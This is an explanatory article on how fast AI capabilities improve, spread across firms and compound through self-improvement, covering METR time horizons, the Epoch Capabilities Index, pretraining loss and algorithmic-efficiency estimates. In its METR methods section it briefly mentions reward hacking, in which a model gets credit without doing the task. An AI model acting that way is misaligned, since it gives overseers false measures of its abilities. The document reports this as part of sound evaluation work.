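# How fast AI improves, spreads across firms and speeds up its own progress: models and evidence

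## What do models of the pace of AI try to predict?

Models of the pace of AI try to estimate how quickly artificial intelligence improves and how quickly it changes work outside the AI field. Economists, AI companies and independent research groups build them, and officials and investors use the results to plan. Most of the models estimate the speed of one of three processes. The first is the growth of capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The second is diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users, who in these models are mostly firms. The third is compounding, in which gains in AI help produce further gains, for instance when a company uses its current system to write the software that trains the next one.

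Forecasters who seem to contradict each other are often predicting the pace of different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) imagine a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first system with the capability will exist, while the economist is predicting when it will measurably affect the labour market. The company that develops the system will probably have it before anyone else does. Firms then have to build the capability into their products and routines, which can take a short or very long time.

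### How the three speeds come apart

AI capability and its diffusion across firms can change at different rates. Suppose that in one year a laboratory's best model goes from doing jobs that take a skilled accountant a day to doing jobs that take a month, but the laboratory keeps the model for its own research. Accounting firms continue to use last year's software, and the share of them using AI stays at a fifth. Suppose instead that the model does not improve, but the share of firms using it rises from a fifth to a half as they learn what it is good for and rewrite their procedures. Accountancy then changes a good deal without any new capability. Sarma and colleagues describe both combinations and report that fast progress with slow use particularly worries some researchers, because outsiders would see little of the gains until the laboratory decided to release them.

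In 2024 OpenAI gave its chatbot, ChatGPT, "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Use then rose sharply, mostly because OpenAI added a switch with GPT-5 that picks the model automatically. The 1% figure is old and covers individuals, so it doesn't show how many firms use AI today, but it does show that millions of people can have access to a capability for months and hardly use it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the difference between deployment and diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to all its customers overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

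AI can also improve quickly or spread widely without its progress compounding. It may improve very fast simply because companies spend more each year on larger computers and more staff, with little contribution from AI itself. Heavy use of AI in research also does not prove that research has sped up. Sarma and colleagues point out that if the remaining problems are getting harder, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

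AI's progress could also compound while most firms notice little change. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI's own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Tasks such as making a program run faster are easy to check automatically, and AI could become very good at them, and so speed up AI research, without getting much better at running a warehouse or negotiating a contract. The distinction is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and progress in one kind of capability may improve the other.

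### Doubling times and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual measure of its speed is the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows in a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. A doubling time of seven months means 3.3-fold growth a year, and one of four months means 8-fold growth. After three years, the slower quantity has grown about 35-fold and the faster one 512-fold.

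These two doubling times describe growth in the time horizon, a measure of capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the time horizon used to double every seven months and has lately doubled about every four. In its examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours a year later. That is an eightfold rise, or three doublings in twelve months. In the year before, the rise was from four minutes to an hour and a half, more than 22-fold. Because gains vary so much from one model to the next, a doubling time is meaningful only as a trend fitted to many models.

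Economists say growth accelerates only when the growth rate itself rises, which means the doubling time shrinks. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is an acceleration, whatever its cause. Growth with a steady four-month doubling time is fast, but it isn't accelerating in this sense, even though each year adds more than the last.

Many quantities that grow exponentially at first end up following an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flattening as they near a ceiling. Diffusion must eventually flatten because the share of firms using a technology cannot exceed 100%, and scores on a fixed test must flatten for the same reason. Within two years, AI models went from a few percent to nearly full marks on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can repair real faults in real software. After that, the scores could no longer be used to measure how fast the models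 were improving. Early data cannot settle whether capability itself has a ceiling anywhere near, because the lower part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Anthropic concedes that its own trends may prove to be S-curves, but says that none of the capabilities it can measure has begun to level off.

### Elasticity and the bottleneck rule

Doubling times describe a trend but don't explain it. To explain it, economists ask how strongly an output responds to each of its inputs. They measure this with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of research results with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 1% more researchers produce about 0.5% more results. Doubling the number of researchers raises results by only about 41%, and it takes four times as many researchers to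 double them.

Elasticities are convenient because they multiply along a chain of effects. If better AI adds to research effort, and research effort adds to the stock of good algorithms, the response of algorithms to better AI is the product of the two elasticities. A low elasticity at any step therefore reduces the overall response. Cunningham and colleagues model compounding with chains that loop back to their starting point. They use these loops to derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and hardware stop growing.

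A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the speed of the whole process when everything else speeds up. Suppose AI can speed up only 50 hours of a 100-hour job. If it does that half ten times faster, the job takes 55 hours, an overall speedup of 1.8 times. If it does that half a hundred times faster, the job takes 50.5 hours. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other 50 hours would remain, so the job can never go more than twice as fast. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of the job that nothing can speed up, which is tenfold if that share is 10% and twentyfold if it is 5%.

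The same job shows why an elasticity measured today may not hold later. At the start, a 1% gain in speed on the AI half speeds up the whole job by 0.5%. Once that half runs ten times faster, it takes only 5 of the remaining 55 hours, and a further 1% gain speeds up the whole job by less than 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues apply equivalent arithmetic to a training run that needs two algorithms, where the compute used by each adds up. If AI improves only one of them, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls until AI begins to improve the other as well.

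Anthropic reports such a shift in computer security. In its first weeks on a project to protect important software, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the limit on the defenders' work moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this pattern is common. They argue that earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of office work that are easy to speed up, so the parts that AI takes on are seldom the ones that limit the pace of the work.

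The rule holds strictly only if the job stays the same, but people can reorganise work to need less of the slow step, or find a substitute for it. Anthropic expects human code review to become a bottleneck if its engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already has an automated reviewer check every proposed change first. How far one input can replace another is therefore among the most important unknowns in these models, and there is little good data on it for AI research.

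### Where the models come from

Research on diffusion starts with older technologies, and the standard comparison is the electrification of American factories. Productivity rose across whole sectors two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, apply this approach to AI and divide a technology's path into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. During adaptation, organisations and habits change around the technology, which may require new rules or the agreement of many parties. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

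Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with electricity has weaknesses. Factories had to buy motors and rebuild their floors, whereas software reaches users immediately over the internet. A sufficiently capable AI system might also help install itself. But electrification was slow largely because factories had to reorganise work, and delivering software instantly doesn't shorten that process.

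Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over the long run, supplies most of the mathematics of compounding. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the stock of ideas already found. A larger stock can speed up discovery, because researchers build on earlier ideas, or slow it down, because the easy ideas have gone. Economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, which suggests that the slowing effect is strong. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could still make growth speed up, even without limit. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added computing power and let AI take over the work of AI researchers step by step.

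The idea that Davidson was modelling is much older. The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He had sketched the same thought in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design an even better one. Vernor Vinge took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before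 the end of the twentieth century.

That date has passed, but this does not refute Good's argument. The gap in the argument is that Good gave a reason to think each machine could design a better successor, but did not say how much better or how long the work would take. If each generation doubled the capability of the last and took half as long to build, starting at one year, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If instead the first redesign added 100%, the next 50%, the next 25%, and so on, every machine would still design a better one, but capability would never reach five times its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion that Good thought certain.

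Later writers call the rapid rise after human-level AI "takeoff", but they disagree on how to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time between human-level and far superhuman AI, which is a measure of capability. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. His definition also depends on diffusion, because output cannot double until people use the technology. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense could therefore happen inside a laboratory while economic output barely changed.

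### The main disagreement

Some researchers expect AI research to accelerate itself within years, while others expect scarce inputs and slow organisations to set the pace. Anthropic, in the first group, says that a system able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It also says that progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose good research problems, because people could concentrate on that small part of the work and leave the rest to machines. By the bottleneck rule, if choosing problems is 5% of the work, research can speed up at most twentyfold, and by less if it also has to wait for computers to run the experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They say a breakthrough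 tomorrow would not change their forecast, since they never assumed that capabilities would stall, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) takes a position in between, accepting that self-improvement is real but denying that it leads to a fast takeoff. Part of the disagreement comes from treating different speeds as one, since a laboratory can speed up its own research while most firms carry on as before. The rest is about how fast the laboratories themselves can go, since they also need chips, electricity, people to judge results and the money to pay for it all.

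## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

Capability growth is the easiest of the three speeds to measure, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Most measurements show that AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. The size of the speedup varies between them, partly because they use different units: hours of human work, points on an index, or how accurately a model predicts text. It is also unclear how closely an hour on a test corresponds to an hour at work.

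### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known figures are the time horizons that METR, a non-profit research group, publishes for leading models. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores what a model could do in practice.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to complete each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its own testers took.

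The model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores each attempt. METR staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing what the task required.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* the human time, the curve is

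ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

where *a* and *b* are the values that best match the model's results. At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which ln *t* = *a*/*b*. At 80% the odds are four to one, so ln *t* = (*a* − ln 4)/*b*. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

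The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. This nearly elevenfold gap implies that the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. When the odds fall this slowly, a model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

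A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than doing each one half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

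Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph based on it does not address reliability, which he considers AI's main weakness. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at the same pace because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. This supports METR's estimate of the growth rate, but not its use of the 50% horizon to describe how long a task AI can currently handle. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who needs dependable work.

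### The trend and its margin of error

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after this change, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

| Period of the trend | Original set (170 tasks) | Enlarged set (228 tasks) |
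|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. The more recent trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a month, mostly because the tasks changed. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

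Individual scores are far less certain than the trend, especially for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks the model usually completes and others it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take people eight hours or more.

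In May 2026 METR listed Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives an 80% horizon of about four hours. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By early September it had listed no newer model, although companies had continued to release stronger ones.

A working month is about 167 hours (assuming 2,000 hours a year), which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. By simple extrapolation, models would reach it about 24 months after Mythos Preview, in spring 2028, at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. They would need 14 months with a four-month doubling time and ten months with the 89-day doubling time.

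The forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. A working month is 5.1 doublings away if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours, but only 1.3 if it is 66 hours. Even with a four-month doubling time, reaching it could therefore take from 5 to 20 months. Reaching it at 80% success requires more doublings, 5.4 from Mythos Preview's four hours, which would take about 22 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one.

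All these dates assume that the exponential trend continues. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The extrapolations also apply only to tasks like METR's. In other fields, METR has found that horizons grow similarly but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

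### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Another way around the short life of benchmarks is to combine many of them. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a statistical model to infer a single score for each AI model from its benchmark results. The index draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A simple average would not work, because few models have been run on the same benchmarks. A model from 2022 would score near zero on today's hard benchmarks, and nobody bothers to run today's models on the old, easy ones. But an old model and a new one can still be compared through an intermediate model that shares one benchmark with the old model and another with the new one.

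The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a similar index made from mathematics questions. If *p* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k*(*θ* − *d*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *k* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the results. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. When *k* is 1, a model one unit better gets it right 73% of the time, and a model two units better 88%. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

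The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The shape of the curve is also a choice. The formula treats two steps in ability as equal if they multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in the same order, but stretch the top of the scale relative to the bottom. A trend that looks straight on one scale would then bend on the other. So a ten-point gain at 150 is not necessarily as useful, or as hard to achieve, as a ten-point gain at 120.

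On this scale GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. The index is much less precise for early models, which have taken fewer of its tests. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro from 152 to 158. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

### Has progress sped up?

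Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record. The lines fit best with a break in April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before the break (90% interval 6 to 11) and by about 15 points a year after it (13 to 18). This is a 1.85-fold speedup, although the data are consistent with anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

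By the five-point rule, the earlier slope means the time horizon doubles about every seven months, and the later slope means it doubles about every four. These rates closely match METR's figures, but the two measures are not independent. Both rely heavily on programming and similar technical tests, so both will overstate progress if those tests do.

Epoch connects the break with the arrival of reasoning models, but its whole interval for the date of the break falls before OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. This may be because Epoch fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines cannot represent a sudden jump in scores, so the best fit starts to bend before the jump.

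Epoch's later test, published in April 2026, allowed for a jump. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

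A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated this. Its conclusions held for all four ways it prepared the data, such as including only record-setting models or only the largest companies' main releases.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the separate lines gave the best predictions, better than the single straight line. In the separate lines, reasoning models start at a higher level and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. But on each measure, some of the upward curves predicted nearly as well. The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but it cannot distinguish a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration. That distinction matters a great deal for forecasts,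 because two straight lines imply a steady new rate while a hyperbola implies ever faster growth.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, so they showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not focused on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. Still, the exception is consistent with how companies train reasoning models. They rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and the three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of such problems. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that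 is harder to check.

The frontier trend also obscures differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI records by developer. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI led the field for most of the time between, so its speedup looked like an industry-wide one. On this reading, each company sped up once, and there is no evidence that the frontier's pace doubled twice.

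### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a newer source of evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Companies have long used this measure internally but rarely published it until November 2026, when OpenAI released its pretraining-loss record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

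OpenAI calculates a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. On a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which Pachocki credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 47% with the recent model. Pachocki associates each of these seemingly small changes with abilities that nobody had predicted from the loss.

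*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined lines to the pretraining loss of the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. At 0.022 a year, the loss fell by less than 0.09 over nearly four years, and 0.08 of that came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI made within about a year. The loss then hardly moved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The recent fall is seven times as fast as the long average, but at most about twice as fast as the step to GPT-4. The user gw (2026),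 in *gw's Shortform*, therefore interprets the drop as OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining.

The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, the same text would contain fewer of them, each would be harder to predict, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 1.00. Uncorrected figures could therefore hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later speedup look larger than it was. But a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot explain a drop that began in 2026.

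The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Results from other companies could help settle this. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, using the same tokenizer. That is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Comparisons with most other developers would need a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as loss per byte of text.

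On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan stresses that the measure leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

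This explains how the ECI could rise faster in 2024 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. Most of the gains in that period came from what companies did after pretraining, and pretraining began to improve quickly again only in 2026. The loss is also no better than the ECI as a measure of capability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that floor, even as each small reduction brings a larger gain in ability.

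### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program, unlike most office work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and cites differences that METR itself lists: models never have to coordinate with anyone, seldom have to work with limited resources, and seldom face consequences for a mistake. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people.

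Automatic scoring overstated the quality of AI agents' work in at least one case that METR checked. SWE-bench tests agents on repairs to real software. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.

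The best evidence on real work comes from inside the AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' success rates on its own researchers' tasks, by month and task length. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its data in November. Naam used these figures to calculate that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

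Naam compares these minutes with the 80% horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores. The predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times too long respectively. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

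Part of the gap comes from the people METR times. They are skilled but new to the project, so METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need a fraction of that. Naam mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If it is, the unexplained gap shrinks to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, or about two doublings. With a four-month doubling time, that is a delay of seven or eight months. If the difference is only threefold, the unexplained gap is still more than tenfold. Nobody has yet measured the difference by timing newcomers and insiders on the companies' own tasks.

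The choice of an 80% success rate also affects the estimated time horizon. In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The horizon is therefore hours long at a success rate of roughly 50%, but only minutes long at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed about the same gap on METR's benchmark. The agents can be useful on tasks that take hours even though they aren't dependable on 15-minute ones, and how much they help depends on how easily someone can spot their failures.

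Naam's claim about growth is harder to assess. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length about as gradually as it did for Opus 4.5, that rise equals between two and three doublings of the 50% horizon in seven months, at least as fast as METR's recent trend. Both findings could be right if the agents improved mainly on long tasks and kept failing short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hold down the success rate.

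## What drives the gains, and how soon do other developers match them?

AI developers can make a more capable model either by training it with more computing power or by using better methods and data to get more out of the same computing power. Adding computing power requires money, chips and electricity, while improving methods and data requires research, and competitors can copy the results.

Researchers divide progress between the two with growth accounting, a technique that economists use to divide a country's growth among its sources. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability, compared with a base year. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the product of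 the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *e*, effective compute grows by *c* × *e*. The logarithms of the two factors add, so compute's share of the growth is ln *c* / (ln *c* + ln *e*). When compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and compute's share is 1.39 / (1.39 + 1.10), or 56%. If efficiency grows 10-fold instead, effective compute grows 40-fold and compute's share falls to 38%.

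Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they estimate how much growth in effective compute would explain the growth in capability, subtract the growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to efficiency. The remainder therefore includes gains from better training data and any errors in measuring compute or capability. Those errors have probably grown, because few figures are available for the training compute of models released after 2024.

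### Estimates of efficiency growth

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law:

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *L*₀ is its lower limit, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by constant factors, and found the factors that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so these factors also give the growth in efficiency. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year (range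 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's time horizons instead. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms, and found that 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. At that rate, doubling the horizon every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) takes nearly 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. If training compute grew 4-fold, efficiency must have grown about 3.4-fold. With their own compute data, Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. The result is very sensitive to how fast the time horizon grows. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives 24-fold growth in efficiency.

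Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now gives a higher best guess of 10-fold a year for the whole training process, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. In the 2026 Epoch AI post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he bases this judgement on many studies and admits that it might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency a year | Share of growth from compute, if compute grows 4-fold a year |
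|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | About 3-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 56% (43 to 70%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | 53% (28 to 68%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 38% (26 to 67%) |

The ranges overlap so much that the studies do not really contradict each other. Part of the difference arises because the 2024 study leaves out everything after pretraining, including the training that produces reasoning models. Ho reports an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute.

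The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland finds that the compute needed for a fixed result falls about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and general-knowledge tests, but more than 10-fold on mathematics and coding. His overall guess is 6.3-fold a year.

The statistical assumptions are another weakness. Ho once assumed that every company has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Companies with the most compute often have the best methods too, so a researcher fitting a model can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Ho accepts that correcting for this could cut his earlier estimate by as much as a factor of nine.

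### Gains that depend on scale

An estimate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. As Ho points out, it implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and removed later improvements one at a time to measure how much extra compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold gain in compute efficiency, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade.

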